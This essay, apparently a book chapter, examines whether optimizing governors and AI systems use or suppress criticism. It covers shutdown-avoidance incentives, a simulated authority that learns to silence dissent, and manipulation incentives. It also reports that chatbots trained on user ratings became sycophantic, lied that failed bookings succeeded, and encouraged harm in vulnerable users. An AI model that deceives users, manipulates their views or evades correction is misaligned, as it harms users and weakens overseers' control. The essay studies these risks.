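Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a similar conclusion about people's power to override an AI. If the AI treats its objective as settled and sees no need for correction, that power is only a risk to its plans. Giving it the goal of human welfare would rule out killing people, but not making sure that they never used their override. Clark concedes that people disagree about how many real systems would treat their objectives as settled, and that a system unsure of its objective can have an incentive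 to preserve the override.

An AI might also obey for reasons unrelated to information. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even to their own detriment. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent that cared about respecting human preferences would care whether it evaded an order that expressed them. Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task. In both cases the AI would accept being overruled because its objective required it, even if the people overruling it had no information it lacked.

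Uncertainty about its objective gives a governor a better reason to listen, but only if it is uncertain about the point in dispute and treats complaints as evidence on that point. The off-switch game meets these conditions easily because it has only one person, who knows what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second person for later work. A town has both drivers and parents, and a council that wanted to learn from them would first need some way to weigh minutes saved against children who cannot cross the road. If it were certain its weights were right, it would have no use for a critic who disputed them.

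## A simulated authority that learns to silence dissent

The town council in the last example got no benefit from critics of its objective, but their protests did it no harm unless it had to obey them. Other governors are harmed whenever people complain, as Chinese provinces were when the central government ranked them by how many petitioners they had. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) presents a mathematical model of an authority in this position that adjusts its rules by trial and error.

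### What each side wants

Each person in the model has two fixed traits. Desired dissent, δ, runs from 0 for someone who doesn't want to object to 1 for someone who wants to object as strongly as possible. Boldness, β, measures how much the person cares about speaking freely compared with avoiding punishment. In each round, each person chooses how much dissent, a, to express, up to δ.

The authority controls three settings. Tolerance, τ, is the amount of dissent it permits. Surveillance, ν, affects how likely it is to notice what someone does. Stronger dissent is easier to notice, so the probability of noticing dissent of strength a is ν + (1 − ν)a. Severity, ψ, sets the size of the punishment when the authority notices dissent above its tolerance. Punishment can be uniform, as when a government restricts access for any reporter it considers hostile, or proportional to the excess, like a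 speeding fine.

A person's utility is

β(1 − δ + a) − punishment received

and the authority's utility is

−α × (total dissent expressed) − (total punishment imposed)

where α measures how much the authority minds dissent compared with the cost of punishing it. Punishment counts against the authority because it has to pay for it, for example by hiring moderators or police.

People respond in one of three ways. The table shows what three people with a boldness of 2 would do if punishment is uniform, tolerance is 0.2, surveillance is 0.5 and severity is 1.

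| Desired dissent | Expected utility of speaking freely | Utility of stopping at 0.2 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | Not needed | Complies |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 | Self-censors |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 0.80 | Defies |

With uniform punishment, people with the strongest views are the most likely to defy the authority, because they give up the most by keeping quiet. With proportional punishment, moderate critics instead risk a small offense, while people with stronger views tone them down. If the authority in the example switched to proportional punishment with a severity of 2, nobody with a boldness of 2 would express more than 0.6. Daymude and colleagues think this fits the "lying flat" meme of 2021, in which young Chinese people mildly rejected overwork, mostly online, where the stakes were low.

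### A policy that silences everyone

The authority can end all dissent in any population by tolerating none, observing everything, and threatening a punishment larger than the boldness of the boldest person. Nobody then gains by speaking, so nobody speaks and the authority has nobody to punish. Dissent and punishment both lower the authority's score, so it gets the best possible score when there is neither.

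The proof assumes that people believe the threat and do not act together. The authority's utility also leaves out the cost of surveillance, although real governments pay for cameras and informers. But the result shows why few arrests are poor evidence of tolerance, since a country under this policy would have no protests and no political prisoners.

### How the authority gets there

A real authority rarely knows how bold its people are, and it usually cannot impose such a policy overnight. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated one that starts with moderate, randomly chosen settings and adjusts them by trial and error. In each round, which stands for days or weeks, it changes one setting slightly and keeps the change unless its total cost rises. The simulated population had 100,000 people, with an average desired dissent of 0.25 and an average boldness of 2.

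In the run the paper describes, the authority started with low tolerance but too little surveillance and severity to enforce it, so people said what they wanted. Tougher enforcement would have meant punishing most of the population, so the authority permitted more instead, and by about round 250 it tolerated everything.

The authority then reversed course. When everything is permitted, it punishes nobody, so it can raise severity and surveillance with no downside. It can then lower tolerance a little at a time. Suppose severity is 0.5 and tolerance falls from 1 to 0.95. Even someone with the maximum desired dissent gives up only 0.05 by obeying, and would need a boldness above 10 to defy the rule. Fewer than 1 percent of the simulated population are that bold. If tolerance fell straight to zero at the same severity, that person would need a boldness just over 0.5, and more than three-quarters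 of the population have that much.

Each small cut in tolerance therefore reduced dissent without much punishment. People who had already curbed their dissent a little then curbed it a little more. Around round 750, the boldest were still defiant and the burden of punishment rose sharply, but so many others had fallen silent that the authority could still punish the remaining dissenters. By round 5,000, it had suppressed nearly all dissent.

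Daymude and colleagues compare this run to Mao Zedong's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, which invited criticism of the government, and the crackdown that followed, which sent thousands of critics to penal camps and labor exile. The simulated authority could not have set a trap, because it could not plan. It permitted dissent while that best served its objective and stopped when silence served it better. A governor's early tolerance is therefore weak evidence that it values criticism.

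### Why early boldness deters it

When Daymude and colleagues raised average boldness from 2 to 8, the authority did not learn to suppress dissent within 5,000 rounds. Bold people keep talking after a mild punishment, so punishing them makes the authority worse off without reducing dissent. The authority then abandons the attempt and never reaches the harsher settings that would work.

A larger set of simulations, each lasting 10,000 rounds, produced the same split. If people had a moderate desire to dissent and were bold enough, the authority almost always ended up tolerating nearly everything. In less bold populations, it usually silenced almost everyone. Forrest was surprised that even small amounts of boldness could greatly delay self-censorship, according to Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026).

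This protection depends on the authority moving in small steps. Even for a bold population, there is a policy that silences everyone. In a population of 100,000 with an average boldness of 2, the boldest person would typically score about 24, so a severity of 30 would very probably silence everyone. A governor that could work this out, watch everybody and make its threat believable could skip the stage at which bold people make punishment burdensome. Early boldness would therefore protect less against a highly capable AI than against the simulated authority.

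The model is hard to test because nobody can observe what people would have said if they had not been afraid. Some evidence fits it. For example, visits to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell after the public learned in June 2013 about American online surveillance. The model also leaves out the authority's supporters, who might report dissenters or make them feel outnumbered.

### What a term for information would change

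Dissent can only lower the authority's utility. People's statements have no content in the model, so the authority could never use them to repair a road or cancel a bad policy. The simulation therefore doesn't refute the argument that a rational governor would keep critics for the sake of accuracy, because it leaves out the benefit that argument depends on.

We can add that benefit as an illustration. Let A be the total dissent people express, and suppose the authority gains 20√A from what it learns. The square root means that the first complaints teach it the most and later ones mostly repeat them. If α is 1 and the authority punishes nobody, its utility is

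20√A − A

This is highest when A is 100, where the authority gains 100 points over complete silence. It now has a reason to keep some critics, but the simulated population wants to express about 25,000 units of dissent. The authority would have to value information almost 16 times as highly to want to hear all of it.

An information term therefore stops the authority from silencing all dissent, but it doesn't protect most critics. Even the last hundred units would be at risk if the authority could learn the same things from confidential reports that did not count as dissent. The benefit would also shrink as the authority became more certain of its policies.

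### Redress or silence

The simulated authority also cannot remove the cause of a complaint, because each person's desired dissent is fixed. Suppose instead that a governor can, and that it loses 5 points for each grievance people report, 3 for redressing a grievance, and 1 for silencing the person who has it. With these illustrative numbers, the governor will silence everyone who complains. Better information would not change its choice, because it already knows that the grievances are real.

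Now suppose someone detects the silencing with probability p, and the governor then loses another 20 points. Its expected loss from silencing is 1 + 20p points. When p is above 0.1, this is more than the 3 points it would lose through redress.

The governor may also be able to change p, the detection rate. At 15 percent, silencing loses the governor 4 points, and redress is the better choice. But if the governor can cut the rate to 5 percent by giving up half a point for secrecy, silencing loses it only 2.5 points in total and becomes the better choice again. The penalty also has to come from someone the governor cannot silence, like the Australian court that could rule against Robodebt.

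Detection may not be enough if redress is expensive, as it was for the Chinese city that refused the insurance refund. If redress lost the governor 6 points instead of 3, it would score higher by leaving a reported grievance unresolved, which loses 5. A detection rate above 20 percent would then stop it from silencing people, but their problems would remain.

The governor would choose redress even without any threat of detection if it lost 5 points for every unresolved grievance, reported or not. It would then lose 6 points by silencing and still only 3 by redress. This penalty would be hard to apply because someone would have to count unreported grievances.

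### When a score rewards changing people's minds

A governor can also reduce complaints by changing what people think. An objective creates an influence incentive when it gives a system a reason to change the people or signals by which it is judged. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives a two-part test for this incentive, using a program that chooses social media posts to maximize clicks. The program may have an incentive to change a user's opinions if the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect the clicks. For example, it might stir up users' emotions if emotional people click more predictably.

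Researchers draw these relationships as a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the system's decision, through the opinion, to its score, so removing the link on either side of the opinion removes the incentive.

The same paper gives a test for the value of information, and a governor can pass both tests. Suppose superiors score a town council on the number of complaints about its traffic lights. Complaints that arrive before the council retimes the lights can help it choose a better timing, while those that arrive afterwards lower its score. The council therefore has a reason to listen to the early complaints and to discourage the later ones.

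A diagram does not show how strong an incentive is. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) add that a system may not act on an incentive, for instance because it has had too little training. They expect influence incentives to be common where influencing people takes little effort.

A governor that learned its objective from people, instead of starting with a fixed score, could still have a reason to influence them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10, and success as a doctor 1. If the mother would recommend banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls this kind of learning "riggable".

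They also simulated an agent whose parents would both recommend medicine. Until it asked them, the agent gave medicine and banking equal weight, so it valued going straight for the banker's money at 4.9, after a small penalty for moving. Asking would have left it with less than 1. It learned not to ask, much as Australian officials avoided asking whether Robodebt was lawful. The theorem that free information never hurts does not apply here, because the answer would have changed the agent's goal as well as its beliefs.

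People's preferences can also change after a system has learned them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this at first, so the AI would lose 100 points, but once he believed the theories he would want more, and each further exposure would earn 100. An AI scored on Bob's preferences at each moment would have a net gain by the third step. A governor that worked this way would not need to punish its critics, because in time they would approve of it.

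### Remedies and their costs

Everitt and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to reward the social media program for the clicks a model predicts it would have received if users had kept their original opinions. The program would then gain nothing by changing those opinions, as long as the predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts. A governor scored this way would also gain nothing by responding when people changed their minds for good reasons.

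Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest a more flexible method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and it is hard to say what state it should be in, as may be true of political beliefs. They train a system only on those effects of its actions that reach its score without going through the delicate part. In their demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and scores 10 points, while one trained by the new method takes the long route and scores 1.

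A governor trained in this way would not silence critics to improve its score, but it would have no reason to keep them either, so it might close a complaints office to save money. Its actions can also change opinions as a side effect. In a simulated recommendation system, the method slowed the change in users' tastes but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Designers also have to estimate how opinions would have developed if the system had acted differently, and they cannot learn this from experiments alone over more than one step.

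Armstrong and colleagues would give the system a goal that it cannot affect, such as whatever people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had turned the system on. The system could still put its own note in the envelope, but would gain nothing by it. However, people would have to settle a great deal in advance, because if they can modify the learning process while the system is running, the system can almost certainly rig it. That is a serious drawback for a government, whose citizens need to be able to change its aims.

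Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose users' preferences can change, and found a weakness in each.

| Preferences the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those people have at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Those they have at the end | Ignores any objections they had earlier |
| Those they had at the start | Can stop them from changing their minds |
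| Those they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Those they have at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May prevent the AI from doing much at all |
| Those that apply to the next step only | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| One set that designers consider correct | Requires someone to decide which set is correct |
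| Every set they could come to have, none of which may be worse off than if the AI did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

An AI scored by people's final preferences has the most freedom to influence those preferences, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models trained on human ratings flatter their users. The last objective in the table is the safest, since it permits influence only when people would accept it both before and after their preferences changed. But it requires a clear definition of doing nothing. If an AI already ran a tax office, for example, ceasing to collect taxes would not count as doing nothing, because that would also change people's lives and opinions.

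## Language models trained on user approval

The simulated authority learned to silence people because any dissent lowered its score. Companies that make chatbots want people to like the answers, which is a friendlier aim, but a chatbot can win approval without giving better answers. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days.

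### Ratings as reports and as rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to work as an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model begins this later stage by imitating good responses. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own responses, OpenAI rates them, and training makes responses like the highly rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

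A thumbs-down is a complaint, and usually a useful one, because something has gone wrong. Once these clicks count toward the model's rating, however, training favors whatever prevents them, whether that is a better answer or just a more pleasing one. A town council scored on complaints about its traffic lights has the same mixed incentive, but someone on the council would have to decide to discourage complaints, while training can have that effect without anyone deciding on it.

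Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

A modest bias in users' ratings is enough to train a model to endorse their mistakes. Suppose 100 users ask a model about something they are mistaken about, and it agrees with 20 of them and corrects the other 80. Users approve of three-quarters of the agreeing answers (15) and half of the corrections (40). Most of the approved answers are still correct, but 27 percent endorse the mistake, compared with 20 percent of all the answers. If each round of training made the model answer in the proportions that users had just approved, more than half of its answers would endorse the mistake after four rounds.

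### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. An update that month combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

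OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it, and its automated tests generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), cites four employees as saying that people were also more likely to come back to this version daily.

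Some expert testers who had also talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, so the testers had only their impression as evidence against the favorable numbers. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

It is unclear how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a fairly precise warning from the people whose job was to give one. Like Israel's devil's advocate unit, the testers could not make anyone act on their warning.

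OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and ChatGPT's most vocal users immediately complained. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

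The ratings and the public complaints probably differed because users were judging different things. A user rating a single answer may simply enjoy the compliment, but one who sees the same compliment given to a soggy cereal cafe learns that it is worthless. Users discovered this by comparing notes, as the parents in Jiangsu had to do before they could blame the battery factories.

OpenAI added user approval to the model's reward signal, then relied on user approval to decide whether the model was good enough to release, so its review was likely to miss the same flaws as the training. If testers had been able to delay the release, the flaw in training would have done much less harm.

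The rollback prompted by complaints also removed only the most obvious sycophancy, and a milder form remained in use until the summer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding.

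### Changes to release decisions

After the episode, OpenAI committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior or personality, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, describes new tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot and other problems.

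These rules give an internal critic's impression more weight against a favorable number, but the company still depends as much on users' approval. That same October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model OpenAI had released in August was not connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A company can meet such a goal by making its product more useful, but the testers may again have to argue against favorable numbers.

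### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already found worse behavior the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even then and already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process.

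| Situation | What tended to win approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful | Support for the idea | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant first experience of it | Leave out the risks |
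| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

Before the training, the chatbot behaved acceptably in almost all of these situations, though it sometimes gave bad advice to undecided users and often agreed with users' political views. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The training created an incentive to influence users, since the chatbot could raise its score by changing what they believed or did.

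The booking failure is the situation most like government. The user could not see whether the tool had worked, much as someone who appeals against a tax bill cannot see whether the office has filed the appeal. By hiding the error, the chatbot avoided a complaint without removing its cause. But the chatbot had no way to make the booking work, so the experiment does not show whether it would still have lied if it could have fixed the problem.

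### A few vulnerable users

Not everyone who wants to do something harmful will approve of encouragement, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which most simulated users rewarded sound advice and only 2 percent rewarded harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2 percent from hints in their background information, which might describe them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them to do harmful things and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the background information did not describe anyone as gullible.

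Averages hide this kind of failure. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change in the trained chatbots, and none in the version with 2 percent. A government that judged a complaints system by average satisfaction could likewise miss serious mistreatment of a small group, especially if that group also gave good ratings.

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behavior into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

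The second remedy was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before the chatbot learned from them. This often helped, though no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. In the conversations about harmful desires and politics, the chatbot could still learn bad behavior from borderline examples the filter let through.

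When the researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this result suggests that an overseer who asks for reasons may get sincere-sounding ones for a policy that exists because it scored well.

The users were all simulated, and Williams and colleagues called one of the four situations unrealistic. They found the same pattern in other small models with up to 27 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Nobody has repeated the experiment on real vulnerable people, since doing so could harm them.

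### What real users reward

Later research has looked at ratings from real people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that a person might form false beliefs or hand over moral judgments or personal decisions to the AI. The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could distort a person's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

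In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe signs of these problems had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The rate was also above average when people appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice in a way that did not fit their values, which they often said they regretted. The ratings therefore seem to reflect the errors people noticed but not those that misled them. The study does not show how the same people would have rated a better answer.

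Instead of training directly on such clicks, developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, it neither increased nor reduced the problem much. These broader standards seem to partly offset the bias in raw ratings.

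*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, concluded that predictions of users' thumbs-up clicks were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often click at the end of a conversation, while exchanging thanks and compliments with the chatbot. They also tend to reward the answer that follows a clarifying question rather than the question itself. A chatbot trained on these clicks could therefore learn to ask fewer questions and find out less about what people want.

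Sycophancy may have causes other than ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training, which includes imitation as well as ratings, sometimes did. Training a model to sound warm can also make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users stated a belief.

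Criticism helps a model only if it leads to more changes from wrong answers to right ones than from right to wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls these "progressive" and "regressive" changes. Yao and colleagues found that when a user suggested an alternative, most of the assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. An administration that behaved this way would be easy to persuade and may look responsive to criticism, but it would learn very little from its critics.

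### How often models side with users

Estimates of sycophancy vary widely with the model, the topic and the definition. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) summarizes earlier studies, which found that some models matched users' views in more than 90 percent of cases and that models switched to a user's answer 58 percent of the time. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) concludes from such work that no single measure of agreement can capture the problem.

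The best-known comparison of models with people is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. For some of the questions, they chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

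In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the other group did and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel. It made no clear difference whether the chatbot sounded friendly or neutral, or whether participants thought the advice came from a person.

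People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view. A chatbot that talks to only one side can please that side at the other's expense, which would be much harder for a mediator who talks to both.

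*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) is more reassuring. In the study, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting stock prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then used a chatbot, which offered 63 percent more arguments for that choice than against it. Even so, chatbot users who had started out leaning in opposite directions ended up closer together than those who had no chatbot. Accuracy improved slightly in tasks with a correct answer. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

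The two experiments are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot. Biased advice can be worse than candid advice and still include something useful that a person had overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, its moderating effect largely disappeared. People may also be less interested in hearing the other side of a quarrel than the other side of an investment decision.

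Developers have some reason not to make their models more flattering. In the same study, participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time. People may like about as much flattery as current models already provide, which would limit the problem but not remove it.

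### Where newer models have improved

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists reduced sycophancy among GPT-5's main advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the card's sycophancy scores, which fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 percent less common for free users and 75 percent for paying users.

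*GPT-5s Are Alive* calls the change welcome but raises the concern that developers who train against obvious flattery will eventually get flattery that people do not notice. The chatbot that learned to discourage bookings once it could no longer lie about them is a small example. Lower scores may reflect a real improvement, but tests designed around the old kind of flattery might not detect a new one.

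*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations where people asked for personal guidance, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. The rate was twice as high when people pushed back. Anthropic then built practice conversations about relationships, in which another copy of Claude graded the answers against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 was about half as sycophantic in conversations about relationships as the previous version, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic could not tell how much of the improvement came from the practice conversations, because other parts of the training had also changed.

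The grades in that training came from written principles instead of users' approval. This suggests that training a helpful assistant need not make it sycophantic, and that developers can reduce sycophancy once they decide to measure it.

Many users notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some people tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately weak business ideas, and others asked a competing chatbot the same question. But people who were isolated or dealing with trauma often wanted the affirmation and found it helpful. If a chatbot is misleading some of them, they may be the least likely to complain.

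### From chatbots to government

A chatbot has no power over the people it flatters. They can stop using it, switch to a competitor or publish an embarrassing conversation, and OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery quickly partly because users did these things. A government's AI might face no competitor and might control what people could publish. The GPT-4o episode therefore shows how well complaints can work when people are free to leave and to publish, and an optimizing governor could remove both freedoms.

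Flattery is also different from silencing dissent. A sycophantic chatbot may well agree that someone's landlord or local council has treated them badly, which could encourage them to complain. Its training discourages dissatisfaction with the chatbot itself. The problem becomes more serious when the chatbot represents the institution people are complaining about.

Suppose a benefits office used a chatbot to answer complaints and trained it on the rating each person gave at the end. The chatbot could tell a woman whose payment had not arrived that she was right to be upset and that someone was looking into her case. She might give it a good rating and still wait another month for the payment. In the Chinese district that scored officials partly on public satisfaction, some replies earned good ratings even when officials took no action. A chatbot trained on millions of conversations could probably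 earn such ratings more often.

This would be pacification, even if nobody at the office intended it. The Chinese counties that locked up petitioners knew what they were doing, and the Australian officials who avoided legal advice at least suspected what the advice would be. But OpenAI trained and released a sycophantic model even though its own guidelines discouraged sycophancy. A benefits office might have even more trouble noticing the problem, because each person would get a private answer that suited them, and none of them would know how many others were waiting for the same payment.

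## Designs that make an AI use criticism

A benefits chatbot that answers each person in private could please them all without fixing anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that also collects people's views in private, but it has to produce one statement that the whole group can read and criticize. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree.

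### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine in Britain on groups, usually of five people. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each person first spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predicted rankings using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, then shows the group the top-ranked drafts.

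The participants then vote by ranking the statements themselves. Each of them privately writes a critique of the winner, and the first model uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The group ranks these too, and each person then chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The second model learned from the rankings of earlier participants, so the Habermas Machine is optimized for approval, much like the chatbots that learned to flatter their users. But its statements need approval from people who disagree with one another, not just from one user at a time, so flattering one side would lose votes from the other.

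### What the critiques changed

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one of them, a member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus promised for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. However, the mediators were not professionals and the groups did not critique their statements, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well the machine uses criticism.

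A better test is whether the critiques improved the machine's own statements. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 percent of comparisons, but they might have liked it more only because they had worked on it longer. Tessler and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques, but the machine was given them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others, so the machine had evidently used the critiques.

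The critiques also gave minorities more influence over the text. The researchers converted opinions and statements into numbers and placed them on a line between the two sides of each question. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques.

Participants' own views tended to move toward the majority, so a dissenter could get better wording in the statement and still lose supporters. The side that began as the majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, while the minority gained them in 20 to 26 percent.

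Groups ended up less divided, and their average agreement score rose by about eight points. The score is the percentage of people on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split four to one scores 60. It did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Human mediators seemed to bring groups together about as much when their statements beat the machine's, which suggests that private mediation matters more than who does it.

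### Resolving disagreement or smoothing it over

These results could mean that the machine helps people work through their differences. Participants endorsed the statements after a chance to criticize them, and their criticism changed the text. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement". The machine does not seem to have pressured everyone into agreeing. Participants reported no change in their own view in 60 percent of discussions, and when 200 people who represented the British population used the machine, their views on Brexit did not shift.

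But a statement can also win votes by avoiding the point in dispute. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that participants' rankings cannot show whether a group has reasoned its way to common ground or merely received wording everybody can accept. Other critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that a machine built to maximize agreement may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind.

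Flechtner proposes a test that could help settle the matter. Before and after a discussion, participants rate a list of considerations, such as fairness or cost, and rank a list of policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are and how similar their rankings are, on a scale from −1 to 1. The pair's score is

1 − 2 × |similarity of ratings − similarity of rankings|

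and the group's score is the average over all pairs. The table uses made-up figures to show what the score rewards.

| Pair of participants | Similarity of considerations | Similarity of policy rankings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Disagree on both | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Prefer similar policies for different reasons | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Two people who disagree about everything can get a perfect score if their different conclusions follow from their different reasons. If the machine brought people's choices together without affecting their reasons, the score would tend to fall. The 2024 experiments did not measure this, so they are compatible with both readings.

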